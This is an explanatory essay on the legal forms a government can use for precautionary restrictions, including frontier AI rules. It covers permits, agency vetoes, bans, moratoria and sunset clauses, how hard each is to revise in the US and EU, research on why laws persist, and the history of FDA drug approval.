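# Permits, Bans, Moratoria and Sunset Clauses as Legal Forms for Precautionary AI Restrictions

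## The legal forms and what it takes to change each

A precautionary restriction is a legal limit that a government imposes before anyone has proven harm, because the harm could be severe or irreversible. Governments have placed such limits on new drugs, pesticides, food additives, genetic engineering and research on human embryos, and more recently on artificial intelligence. The AI restrictions range from city rules on facial recognition to proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments write these limits with incomplete evidence and have to expect better evidence later, which may support loosening or tightening them.

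How hard it is to tighten or loosen a restriction depends largely on its legal form. Two laws that forbid the same thing when they take effect can be very different ten years later, because an official could revise one with a signature while the other needed a vote of the legislature. The revision lag is the time between when decisive evidence arrives and when the legal rule changes. A single law can have a short lag for tightening and a long one for loosening, or the reverse, so it makes sense to measure the two separately.

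### The forms

A permit regime, also called default-deny licensing, forbids an activity until an authority approves it case by case. An AI version would bar a company from training a model above a compute threshold (a set number of training operations) until a federal agency approves that training run. Permit regimes vary a good deal in how closely the agency looks. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, for which the agency gathers facts and deliberates about one applicant's plans, from general permits, which cover a whole class of activity in advance with little scrutiny of each user. A general permit with generous terms can come close to imposing no restriction.

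An agency veto reverses the default, so the activity may go ahead unless an authority blocks it. For example, a developer might have to notify an agency 90 days before releasing a frontier model, and could release it if the agency did not object within that period.

In a statutory prohibition, the legislature writes the ban into an act and gives no authority the power to grant exceptions. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or manipulate non-consensual intimate material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes this as one of two new prohibitions.

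A moratorium is a ban intended to be temporary. It ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. For example, a state could stop its police from using facial recognition until 2030, or until a federal laboratory certifies that the software is equally accurate for all groups. If the law doesn't name anyone to decide whether the condition has been met, or the condition is as vague as "scientific consensus", the moratorium works much like a permanent ban.

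A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress could, for example, require frontier developers to report their safety tests under a law that lapses after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. Legislators can add a sunset clause to any other form, including a permit regime.

### Changing the law in the United States

A statutory prohibition lasts until a court strikes it down or Congress passes another statute to end it. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber has to override a veto. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill to lift a ban or to strengthen a weak one, and they don't have to hold the floor to do it. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, reports that the Democrats will hold 56 seats from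 January and will still need Republican votes for most legislation. A simple majority is enough for nominations and budget measures, and it could also override the 60-vote rule, but Democratic senators disagree about whether to do so.

Much American regulation sits a level lower, in rules that agencies write under powers from Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default method, which lawyers call notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* gives the sequence:

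1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority.
2. It takes comments from the public, typically for at least 30 days, and reviews them.
3. It publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the comments.
4. It generally waits at least 30 more days before the rule takes effect.

A White House office reviews both the proposal and the final text of significant rules, and the agency must add a cost-benefit analysis if the rule is economically significant. Opponents can then sue. A court may throw out a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority, violates a constitutional right or was issued without a required procedure. A court can also order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, which gives people who want a change some leverage over a reluctant agency.

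Agencies must generally amend or repeal a rule by the procedure they used to issue it, so on paper a rule is no easier to loosen than to tighten. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* for this requirement.

An agency may skip the full process and go straight to a final rule where that process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies that do this now nearly always invite comments anyway. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that they did so for 99 percent of the interim final rules it reviewed, compared with 63 percent of comparable major rules in its 2012 report. Congress can also overturn a rule by fast-track procedures under the Congressional Review Act, or deny an agency the money to write or enforce one, according to the Congressional Research Service's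 *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. The fast track avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and once a rule is overturned this way, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one without new legislation.

Estimates of how long a rule takes differ, mainly because they measure from different starting points. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen, counting from when an economically significant rule first appeared on the government's regulatory agenda, found an average of about two and a half years, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2009, GAO traced 16 rules from initiation to final text and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* starts later, at the published proposal, and finds a median of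 401 days, with 46.3 percent of rules finished in under a year. The longer estimates are closer to the actual revision lag, but even they leave out the time before an agency decides to take up a problem.

Deciding a single permit is the least demanding of the three procedures. The agency applies existing rules to one applicant's evidence, so new evidence can change the next decision without a change in the law. A decision binds only the applicant, and if a court overturns it, the rest of the regime stays in force. Revoking a permit is harder than refusing one because the APA requires the agency to first give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

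### Changing the law in the European Union

The EU's counterpart to passing an act of Congress is the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve it. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, but they normally can't start the process themselves. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) reports that, in the parliamentary term that ended in 2024, the procedure took 17 months on average when the institutions agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second.

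The first amendment of the AI Act went faster, taking a little over eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, the Council voted on it on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment delayed key obligations but also added prohibited practices. The obligations for many high-risk systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August, and that deadline probably sped up the process. The procedure can therefore take about eight months under pressure, but it probably takes longer normally.

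A delegated act, by which the Commission amends specified parts of a law without a new law, is quicker. The EU treaty, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, requires the original law to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and reserves the "essential elements" of an area for the legislature. The Commission consults experts, including some from the member states, and adopts the act. According to the Council of the EU, Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and can extend this period once. If neither objects, the act enters into force. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. The original law can also allow either body to revoke the Commission's power.

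Much depends on what the original law opened to amendment. The AI Act lets the Commission revise the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but not the list of prohibited ones. Delegated acts must also be general, so the Commission can use one to rewrite a category but not to approve one company's product.

### Old statutes after Chevron

An American agency can try to regulate a new technology under an old statute. This avoids the need for new legislation, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. In June 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed this option.

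For the previous forty years courts had followed *Chevron*, a 1984 decision about air pollution. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen. In *Chevron*, the words "stationary source" could mean each piece of polluting equipment or a whole plant. The EPA had changed its reading over time, and the Court accepted the latest one. A new administration could thus tighten or loosen a rule without any change to the statute.

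The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to the majority, a statute has a single best meaning, fixed at enactment, which courts must determine for themselves. Judges may still give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and has kept to it since. A new interpretation that extends an old statute to AI would meet neither condition. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, listed AI among the fields where she expected courts to play a commanding role, asking, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

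Agencies still have considerable discretion where Congress has delegated it. Some statutes direct an agency to define a term or to regulate where "appropriate", and the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts must respect such delegations while enforcing their limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) adds that courts will continue to review policy choices within a delegated power deferentially. However, the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a transformative choice of great political or economic consequence. Licensing all frontier AI under a general consumer protection statute would very likely trigger this doctrine.

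The practical effect of *Loper Bright* is less certain. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* covers 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won on the meaning of their statutes in 57 percent of them, compared with about 70 percent historically under *Chevron*. This 13-point gap is a rough guide at best, because the center is an advocacy group that opposes the ruling and the mix of cases people bring may have changed along with the law. The count is compatible with a Justice Department attorney's view, reported by Lucero (2026) in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, that appeals courts have mostly sided with agencies. The more important finding for drafting is that agencies won most often where the court found that Congress had meant to give them discretion.

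Agencies may also have rarely used the freedom they lost. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* summarizes a study by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack of the regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld between 2004 and 2024 as reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The agencies rarely reversed themselves later. That is good evidence against the idea that agencies change course with every election, but it has little bearing on AI, where the problem would be a first reading of an old statute rather than a reversal. If Congress wants an AI law to stay adjustable, it now has to write the power to adjust it into the text.

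### Five questions for any restriction

The same five questions can be put to a drug law, a pesticide approval or an AI bill.

1. Who can change the rule? It may be a legislature, an agency or an official with one application on the desk. Ask separately about loosening and tightening, since a law can let an agency add to a list without letting it take anything off.

2. What happens if nobody acts? Under a statutory prohibition or a permit regime, inaction keeps the activity illegal. Under an agency veto it lets the activity proceed, and under a sunset clause or a dated moratorium it ends the restriction. Legislatures are busy and often deadlocked, so this default decides a great deal.

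3. Who must prove what? A permit applicant usually has to show that the activity meets a standard such as safety. Under a veto the agency has to find grounds for blocking it. Under a statutory prohibition no amount of proof obliges anyone to do anything; it can only persuade legislators.

4. Does the restriction let anyone produce evidence? A ban on selling a product may leave laboratory work alone, while a ban on the research cuts off the findings that could justify lifting it. Permits can do better than merely allow research. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, lists the revealing or developing of information among the six benefits that Biber and Ruhl see in permits, since an applicant has a reason to run the tests.

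5. How long did past changes take? Formal procedure gives only the minimum. The useful figure runs from the decisive evidence to the new rule, and it includes the years in which nobody proposed anything.

### A worked example of revision lag

Suppose an activity has a 0.7 probability of being safe, in which case it brings benefits of 10 a year, and a 0.3 probability of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 40 a year. After 2 years, evidence settles which it is. Society's loss, relative to having a government that knew the truth from the start, is the benefits forgone if the activity is safe or the damage suffered if it is harmful, without discounting.

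Before the evidence arrives, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for each year of restriction and 0.3 × 40 = 12 for each year of permission. It is therefore better to restrict at first, even though the activity is probably safe. What happens after the evidence arrives depends on the lag.

Evidence takes 2 years to arrive, so a ban that the legislature lifts 10 years later keeps a safe activity off the market for 12 years, at an expected cost of 7 × 12 = 84. A permit regime that reacts within 1 year of the evidence keeps the activity off the market for only 3 years, at an expected cost of 7 × 3 = 21. If the government allows the activity and bans it 3 years after the evidence, a harmful activity runs for 5 years, at an expected cost of 12 × 5 = 60. The slow ban is the worst of the three, though it would have beaten permission if the legislature had lifted it within about six and a half years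 of the evidence. A 10-year delay is plausible because restrictions tend to be easier to adopt than to remove, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Permission has a higher expected cost than the permit regime however quickly the government tightens, since the 2 years before the evidence arrives already account for 12 × 2 = 24.

If a sunset clause ends the ban after 5 years and the legislature renews it only when the activity has turned out harmful, the expected loss falls to 7 × 5 = 35. But if the legislature lets a needed ban lapse and takes 3 years to pass it again, the harm in those years adds 12 × 3 = 36, for a total of 71.

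The ranking changes if the harm is irreversible. Suppose the damage, once begun, continues for 20 years whatever the law does, as it might after the release of a living organism or a model's weights. The loss under permission rises to 12 × 20 = 240, and banning the activity quickly after the evidence arrives does not reduce it. The loss under the slow ban is still 84, so the slow ban is now much better than permission. It is better whenever the damage lasts longer than 7 years.

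If a ban also stops the research, the evidence never arrives and nobody has grounds to lift the ban. The loss over 20 years is then 7 × 20 = 140. If the harm is reversible, permission is much better, with a loss of 60.

| Expected cost | Basic case | Irreversible harm | Ban stops research | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 84 | 84 | 140 | 140 |
| Permit regime | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Permission, then a ban | 60 | 240 | 60 | 240 |

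The permit regime's expected cost stays at 21 only if the agency decides within a year and can let applicants run trials that do no damage themselves. If the harm is irreversible and trials of a harmful activity have a one-in-ten chance of causing it, the expected cost rises by 0.1 × 240 = 24, to 45. If that chance is about one in two, the permit regime does no better than the ban that stops research altogether.

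## Why laws outlast the reasons for them

In the worked example, the slow ban did badly because the legislature took 10 years to lift it after the evidence arrived. Delays that long do happen. Congress put cannabis in the strictest category of controlled drugs in 1970, and it was still there fifty years later. Most research on the causes of such delays covers wartime controls, ballot measures, federal agencies and repealed statutes rather than safety regulation. It gives strong evidence that laws persist, and weaker evidence that restrictions persist longer than permissions, as the ratchet effect implies.

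### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known account is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs found that the U.S. government grew in jumps during the twentieth century, above all in the two world wars and the Great Depression. In his model, government grows at its normal rate until a crisis, then expands quickly and stays large while the crisis lasts. It shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back to its earlier path. Some wartime powers survive in statutes and court rulings. Higgs's Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Government Growth*, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

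Higgs was more interested in the government's authority over economic decisions than in its spending. He argued that governments in a crisis prefer commands to purchases because commands hide the cost. An army of draftees costs taxpayers less than an army of volunteers, and the draftees bear the difference. Precautionary restrictions also hide their cost. A ban costs the treasury almost nothing, and most of the loss is in products and findings that never come to exist.

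Other scholars had argued that governments do not shrink back fully because officials and their clients defend the programs they depend on. Higgs agreed but thought this was not enough to explain it, and added that beliefs also change. People who live under new controls notice that the predicted disasters have not happened. Officials get better at running the controls, and some citizens build careers around them. After a few years the public tolerates powers that it would once have rejected.

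Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy, even though it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression. This suggests that government would have grown a good deal without crises, but it does not refute Higgs, who never claimed they were the only cause of growth. His evidence is also only indirect for a single safety rule, because the total reach of government can rise even while legislatures repeal many individual rules.

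### What keeps a rule in place

Political scientists call the bodies that can block a bill veto points. A repeal has to get past all of them, so a rule's defenders can keep it in place by controlling just one.

Rules also create groups that gain from them. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a new statute changes business models and creates compliance work that has its own constituency. Frazier gives a small example in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*. American rules require truckers to set out warning triangles when they stop at the roadside, which a driverless truck can't do. Some unions want to keep the requirement, and regulators have not yet approved warning lights on the truck as a substitute.

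A rule can stay in force even when nobody defends it, because legislatures have time for only a fraction of the bills before them. One that does moderate damage every year rarely looks urgent.

Finally, fear of blame discourages officials from lifting restrictions. If people are hurt after a restriction is lifted, everyone knows who signed the order. An official who keeps a restriction ten years too long is less likely to be blamed, because most of the people who would have benefited never find out. Blame is the only one of these mechanisms that clearly favors restriction. Veto points and full agendas protect whatever the current law is, including the absence of any law, and companies that sell an unregulated product will defend their freedom to sell it as hard as others defend a rule.

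### The gridlock interval

*Pivotal Politics*, by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, argues that the decisive vote for changing a law in Congress is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. These veto points make gridlock normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In MIT OpenCourseWare's outline of the process, the middle legislator first proposes a bill or accepts the existing law. The filibuster pivot then decides whether to end debate, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

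A law's strictness can be scored from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (a total ban). Each legislator has a preferred score and votes for whichever option is closer to it. In this example, the two pivotal legislators prefer 40 and 65, and the law is at 60.

A bill to loosen the law needs the vote of the legislator at 65, who already finds it slightly too lax, and a bill to tighten it needs the vote of the legislator at 40, who finds it too strict, so neither can pass. The same holds for any law between 40 and 65, a range called the gridlock interval.

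If reassuring evidence lowers everyone's preferred point by 4, the pivotal legislators are at 36 and 61. The law at 60 is still between them, so it stays in place, even though every legislator wants a looser law than they did before. If the evidence lowers everyone's preferred point by 10, the pivotal legislators are at 30 and 55. Both now want a law looser than 60, so revision is possible. The legislator at 55 will accept any law closer to 55 than the existing one, so the law could fall as far as 50. A shift of 6 would allow a cut of only 2 points, from 60 to 58. *Krehbiel Pivotal Politics*, adambrown.info's notes on Krehbiel's book, likewise concludes that the changes that pass tend to be incremental.

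Tightening this law would take a much larger shift, because the law is near the strict end of the interval. Alarming evidence would have to move everyone up by more than 20 points before the legislator at 40 would agree. For a law at 45, loosening would take a shift of more than 20 points and tightening a shift of more than 5.

The model also offers a simple explanation of Higgs's ratchet. Suppose the law starts at 48 and a frightening accident moves every legislator up by 14 points. The lower pivotal legislator is now at 54 and will accept any law up to 60. If most members want a law at least that strict, they will pass one at 60. When the fright wears off, the pivotal legislators return to 40 and 65, but the law stays at 60, 12 points stricter than before, although nobody's views have changed in the long run. Temporary enthusiasm could loosen a law in the same way. Because gridlock preserves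 changes in both directions, a ratchet toward strictness needs something more, such as blame or scares that are more frequent than bursts of enthusiasm.

These numbers leave out two things that matter for new technologies. First, evidence rarely moves everyone equally, and if the strictest legislators are the hardest to reassure, the law is even harder to change than calculated here. Second, the law's effective strictness can change without a vote. Dickinson and Frazier point out that compute thresholds written for the very largest AI models come to cover many more models than legislators intended, which tightens the restriction every year.

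### How long laws last

Some of the best evidence on persistence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900 and traced whether each was in force in later years. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote was probably about as popular as one that won 49.5 percent, so any lasting gap between policies that passed and policies that failed comes mainly from the result itself.

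Passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones. The gap narrowed in the first few decades, as many rejected policies passed at a later attempt, but hardly changed after that. The pattern was similar across topics and political leanings, and policies with large effects on public budgets lasted about as long as minor ones.

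Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters change their minds about a policy once they live under it, or that policies build their own support. At least for state ballot measures, this is evidence against Higgs's account of changing beliefs and for the explanation based on crowded agendas. Inaction also persists, since about 60 percent of the rejected policies were still absent a century later. Persistence was weaker for policies that had attracted heavy news coverage or directly affected many people, and for taxes and other matters that legislators can adjust by degrees. Restrictions on AI attract a lot of coverage, so they may not last quite as long as the average measure in this data.

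Studies of Congress mostly use survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress repealed any of their provisions (*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, LegBranch, 2010). The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined steadily. Divided government reduced the risk by 25 percent, and it fell another 20 percent if the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber.

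Ragusa's measure counts small repeals, so the core of a law can survive untouched even when the measured rate of repeal is high. He estimated a 52 to 69 percent chance, depending on the coming elections, that Congress would soon repeal something in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law. The estimate was that high mainly because the law had some 1,300 provisions.

Congress rarely repeals major laws. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. They were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently regained power after a long time in the minority. Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after such a period, and the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent,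 according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws and wartime laws were the most likely to be repealed.

Researchers disagree about which laws last. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress amends laws sooner if a politically diverse coalition passed them. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government are more durable in the long run. The two results may be compatible, because Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, while Ragusa counts only repeals. A law passed by a diverse coalition might be amended often but not repealed.

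Agencies seem to follow a similar curve. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. *Political Learning from Rare Events* instead proposes a model in which politicians close an agency only after they have learned how it performs, so the risk of closure should rise at first, as they learn, and fall later.

None of these studies measured whether a law was still justified when Congress repealed it or left it alone. The strongest predictors they found were party fortunes. That fits the claim that revision depends more on politics than on evidence, but does not prove it.

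### The case for temporary laws

If laws persist because no one acts to repeal them, an obvious remedy is to make them expire unless the legislature renews them. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives the fullest defense of this idea and describes temporary statutes as a core tool of the colonial legislatures and the early Congresses. The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, gives the example of the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798, which included a clause ending the law with John Adams's presidency.

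Gersen argues that temporary laws let a legislature facing a new problem act on what it knows and decide again later with better evidence, without having to assemble a coalition for repeal. Gersen also argues that they strengthen the legislature against the executive. A president can veto the repeal of a permanent law but can't veto the expiry of a temporary one, so an administration that wants to keep its powers has to ask the legislature to renew them.

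In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which ends agencies on a fixed schedule unless the legislature renews them. In *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), the advocacy group Common Cause counted 35 states with such laws, a third of which had already extended them to more agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, the Senate passed a federal sunset bill in 1978, but interest declined in the 1980s as budget deficits dominated the agenda.

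Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* reports that state sunset laws closed few agencies. Some states gave up on them. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records that one state ended its sunset act in 1984 and two more ended automatic termination in 1992. Colorado still has its law, but the legislature can now renew an agency for up to 15 years at a time, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*.

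Closures are a poor measure of success, however, since a review can improve an agency that survives it. In Texas, a commission holds public hearings on each agency and recommends that the legislature continue, reform or abolish it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025 and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a statistical comparison of the review rules of all fifty states, finds that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than any other kind of review rule.

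Research on sunset laws has found mixed results, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. One possible reason is that earlier studies lumped different kinds of sunset together. A newer study, described in the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, follows US states from 1963 to 2022 and separates sunsets for agencies, sunsets for individual rules, and reviews led by the executive. Less regulation is the wrong test of a sunset on a precautionary restriction, because a sunset that removes needed and needless rules at the same rate reduces regulation without making the law more responsive to evidence.

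### Why some sunsets end a law and others don't

Three federal laws with expiry dates had very different outcomes. In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semiautomatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September.

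The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, expanded surveillance powers, with 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two. The 2015 renewal ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier. The remaining temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension.

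The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Switzerland has also repeatedly extended its moratorium on genetically modified crops, but California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired.

*The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) applies Krehbiel's approach to temporary laws, and the earlier numbers help to explain the different outcomes. Suppose the law at 60 expires, so the alternative to renewal is 0. The pivotal legislators prefer 40 and 65, and the middle legislator prefers 52. Reassuring evidence lowers each preference by 4, to 36, 61 and 48. All three prefer a law at 48 to no law, so the legislature can pass one at 48, whereas the same evidence left the permanent law at 60.

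This result depends on the legislature rewriting the law. If its leaders are busy and offer only a simple extension, members must choose between 60 and 0. The legislator at 36 is 24 points from 60 and 36 points from 0, so he or she votes for the extension. The law stays at 60, as if it had no sunset clause. Many of the Patriot Act renewals resembled this, since few members of Congress wanted the surveillance powers to lapse entirely.

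A sunset can also end a law that most legislators want. If the lower pivotal legislator prefers no restriction, no renewal can pass, however strict a law the majority supports. The assault weapons ban expired in roughly this way. This is the main risk of a sunset clause in a precautionary restriction on something dangerous, because a minority can end the restriction by waiting for it to expire and blocking its renewal.

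### Routine renewal and lobbying

Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, finds that legislatures repeatedly extend many temporary laws, which then develop inertia. Her case study is a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, then grew in scope and size until it was extremely hard to repeal.

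An expiry date may even make a bad law more secure. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* quotes the law professor Emily Berman, who concluded in 2013 that sunsets in counterterrorism law had "the opposite effect" from the one intended and helped to entrench excessive measures. Frazier describes one way this can happen. Sponsors win over doubtful colleagues by promising a careful review later, but by the time of the review the political mood has changed, or the evaluation leaves out something important. The temporary law then becomes permanent, and the doubters would have done better to oppose it from the start.

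Each deadline also invites lobbying. Companies that profit from a provision have to defend it every few years, and legislators who receive their donations have little reason to settle the matter for good. A restriction on a rich industry is particularly vulnerable, because its supporters have to win every renewal and a single loss ends it.

Better drafting could help with some of this, and Frazier suggests that a law should state the criteria for renewal in advance and support independent evaluators. Reviews without an expiry date have a mixed record. According to Frazier, nine federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that 90 percent of them led to text being revised, clarified or removed. Clarifying a sentence is much easier than lifting a restriction, so the 90 percent figure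 probably overstates how much those reviews achieved.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will take this trouble for AI. They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply general standards such as reasonable care to new facts. That avoids statutes that are hard to change, but courts mostly award compensation after someone has been hurt. Compensation is a weak remedy for harms that are irreversible or too large for any company to pay for, which are the usual reasons for a precautionary restriction.

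### Rigidity as a commitment

Stickiness also has a serious defense. A law that is easy to change responds to lobbying, elections and passing moods as readily as to evidence. In the gridlock example, a lobbying campaign that moved every legislator 4 points toward leniency would fail, just as reassuring evidence that moved them 4 points did. If major repeals mostly follow changes in party strength, as Ragusa and Birkhead found, making repeal easier would probably produce more partisan reversals along with some better-informed ones.

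Rigidity also affects what people do while the law is in force. A company that expects a ban to give way under pressure has reason to develop the banned product and fund lobbying against the ban. If it expects the ban to last, it will put the money into alternatives. Similarly, a country considering a costly restriction will get little reassurance from a neighbor's rule if the neighbor could drop it next month.

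The weakness of this defense is that a voting rule blocks or allows changes based on how strongly legislators are pushed, regardless of the reason. Suppose ordinary lobbying moves legislators by up to 4 points and decisive evidence moves them by 10. If loosening a law takes 5 points, the evidence is enough and the lobbying isn't, but if it takes 20, neither is enough. Legislators can't choose this threshold, because it depends on where the law falls between the pivotal members, whose positions shift with every election.

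Procedures that require reasons, such as notice and comment backed by court review, can separate evidence from pressure somewhat better. A well-funded campaign with no new data has a harder time persuading an agency than a legislature, although presidents can still influence an agency by choosing who runs it.

The argument for rigidity is most convincing when the harm is irreversible, because a government can correct a needless delay but not a mistaken release. The argument applies only to loosening restrictions, so a law could let an agency tighten a restriction on its own as soon as alarming evidence appears, but require a legislative vote to relax it.

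## Drug approval and drug scheduling in the United States

American drug law contains both a permit regime and a near-total ban. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides, one product at a time, which medicines companies may sell. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules, and the strictest, Schedule I, forbids any use outside federally approved research. Officials can revise the permit regime and the ban without a new statute. The FDA has revised the permit regime many times, but most cannabis is still in Schedule I, where Congress put it in 1970 pending further study.

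### From veto to permit

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to apply to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA therefore had a veto, but a drug could reach the market because the agency had not acted in time.

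In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak and told the company that its application was incomplete. Whenever the company sent more material, a new 60-day review period began and Kelsey asked for more. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns, and in March 1962 the company withdrew the application. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Most of the American cases occurred because a gap in the 1938 act let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use. More than 1,000 American doctors had received thalidomide this way.

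The veto worked in this case because Kelsey kept restarting the clock. A less stubborn reviewer would have let the deadline pass.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a drug bill aimed largely at high prices. After newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, both chambers unanimously passed a rewritten version, which became law in October. The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. They also required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The scandal was about thalidomide's safety, so the effectiveness requirement went well beyond what was needed to address it. The episode fits the earlier model, in which every legislator briefly favors stricter law after a frightening accident.

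Congress applied the new test to older drugs too. The FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market since 1938. By 1984, the FDA had found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. Removing these drugs from the market took more than twenty years.

### How applicants produce the evidence

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold, so the permit regime for selling drugs has an agency veto for research inside it. Human testing normally has three phases:

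1. In phase 1 the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
2. In phase 2 it treats up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and what side effects it has.
3. In phase 3 it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random.

Each trial phase exposes more people than the last and begins only after the earlier results look acceptable. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. The company pays for the trials because it can't sell the drug without them, and patents let it recover the cost if the drug succeeds. These incentives are the main reason the FDA can decide on good evidence without running the trials itself. Several proposals to license frontier AI use FDA drug approval as a model.

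The arrangement fails when nobody expects to profit from the evidence. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to leprosy patients who couldn't sleep and saw a painful complication of the disease clear up within days. No company asked the FDA to approve this use until Celgene did at the end of 1996. The FDA approved it in July 1998, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients registered and that women used contraception and took regular pregnancy tests.

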